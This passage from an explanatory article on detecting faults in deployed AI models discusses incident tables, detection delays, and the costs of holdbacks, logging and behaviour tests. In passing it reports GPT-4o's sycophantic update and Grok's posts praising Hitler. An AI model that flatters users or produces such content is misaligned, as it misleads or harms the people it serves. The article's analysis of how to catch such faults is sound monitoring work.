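| Length limit in Claude Code | All users of three models | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | By 20 April | Anthropic |
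| Claude outage | Several models | 22 September 2026, 00:50 UTC | By 00:57 | By 01:17 | Anthropic |

The sycophantic update, Grok's posts and the length limit each reached everyone who used the affected product or model, and someone recognised each within four days. Several faults that reached only some users lasted for weeks or months. Ten cases are too few to establish that faults are found faster when they reach everyone.

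A company can disclose only the faults it knows about. A fault that has gone unnoticed for a year isn't in the table, whether it makes every user's answers slightly worse or affects only 0.1% of users. Including the missing cases could make either kind of fault look harder to detect. If The Decoder is right about the March version of GPT-4o, for example, its milder sycophancy reached everyone and lasted for weeks. Nine of the ten cases also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which may disclose more than other companies or may have had more such faults.

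The faults also differ too much in severity. A chatbot that praises Hitler in public will attract attention at almost any scale, while a program that runs slowly on some people's computers may not. The length limit was a mild fault, and it could have lasted much longer if Anthropic had not already been testing its prompt line by line because of the earlier complaints.

The detection dates don't all mark the same event. Users complained about Claude within days of the first misrouted requests, but Anthropic took about a month to find and fix the fault. This was one of the faster cases if detection means the first complaint, but one of the slower ones if it means the company understanding the fault. For GPT-4o, the date is the day OpenAI reached a decision, though some users had presumably noticed the problem sooner.

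### What each answer costs

Running fewer versions at once slows releases. If a company makes one change at a time and watches each for a week, it can make 52 a year. To go faster without running several versions at once, it has to combine changes, which makes faults harder to explain. OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, and the company suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic.

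Removing feature flags also removes a quick way to turn off a bad change. If employees use only the public version, they no longer try new features before customers do, so customers find the obvious faults that staff would have caught.

If a service answers a billion requests a day and records the configuration for each in a 200-byte label, the labels take up 200 gigabytes a day, which is little for a company of that size. The conversations take up far more space and are much more sensitive. Engineers often need to read them to understand a fault, so privacy limits slow the work, as Willison noted of Anthropic's 2025 investigation. Records are most useful when the company keeps them for a long time, but this also increases the harm if they leak.

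A holdback has bigger drawbacks than labels. The operator has to keep the old model running, and a 1% holdback of ChatGPT's users in 2025 would have left 5 million people without each improvement until the holdback ended. If the new version fixes a dangerous flaw, the operator can hardly justify keeping people on the old one just to compare the two.

Better measures need staff to write the tests and time to run them before each launch, and they can delay good releases. If a company checks 20 kinds of behaviour at the usual 5% level, 64% of harmless updates will fail at least one check. The Bonferroni correction cuts this to about 5%, but the sycophancy test described above would then need about 370 conversations per model instead of 200. That would still cost little compared with training a model. Counting mentions of goblins would have cost even less, but nobody had a reason to do so until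 a researcher noticed a few.
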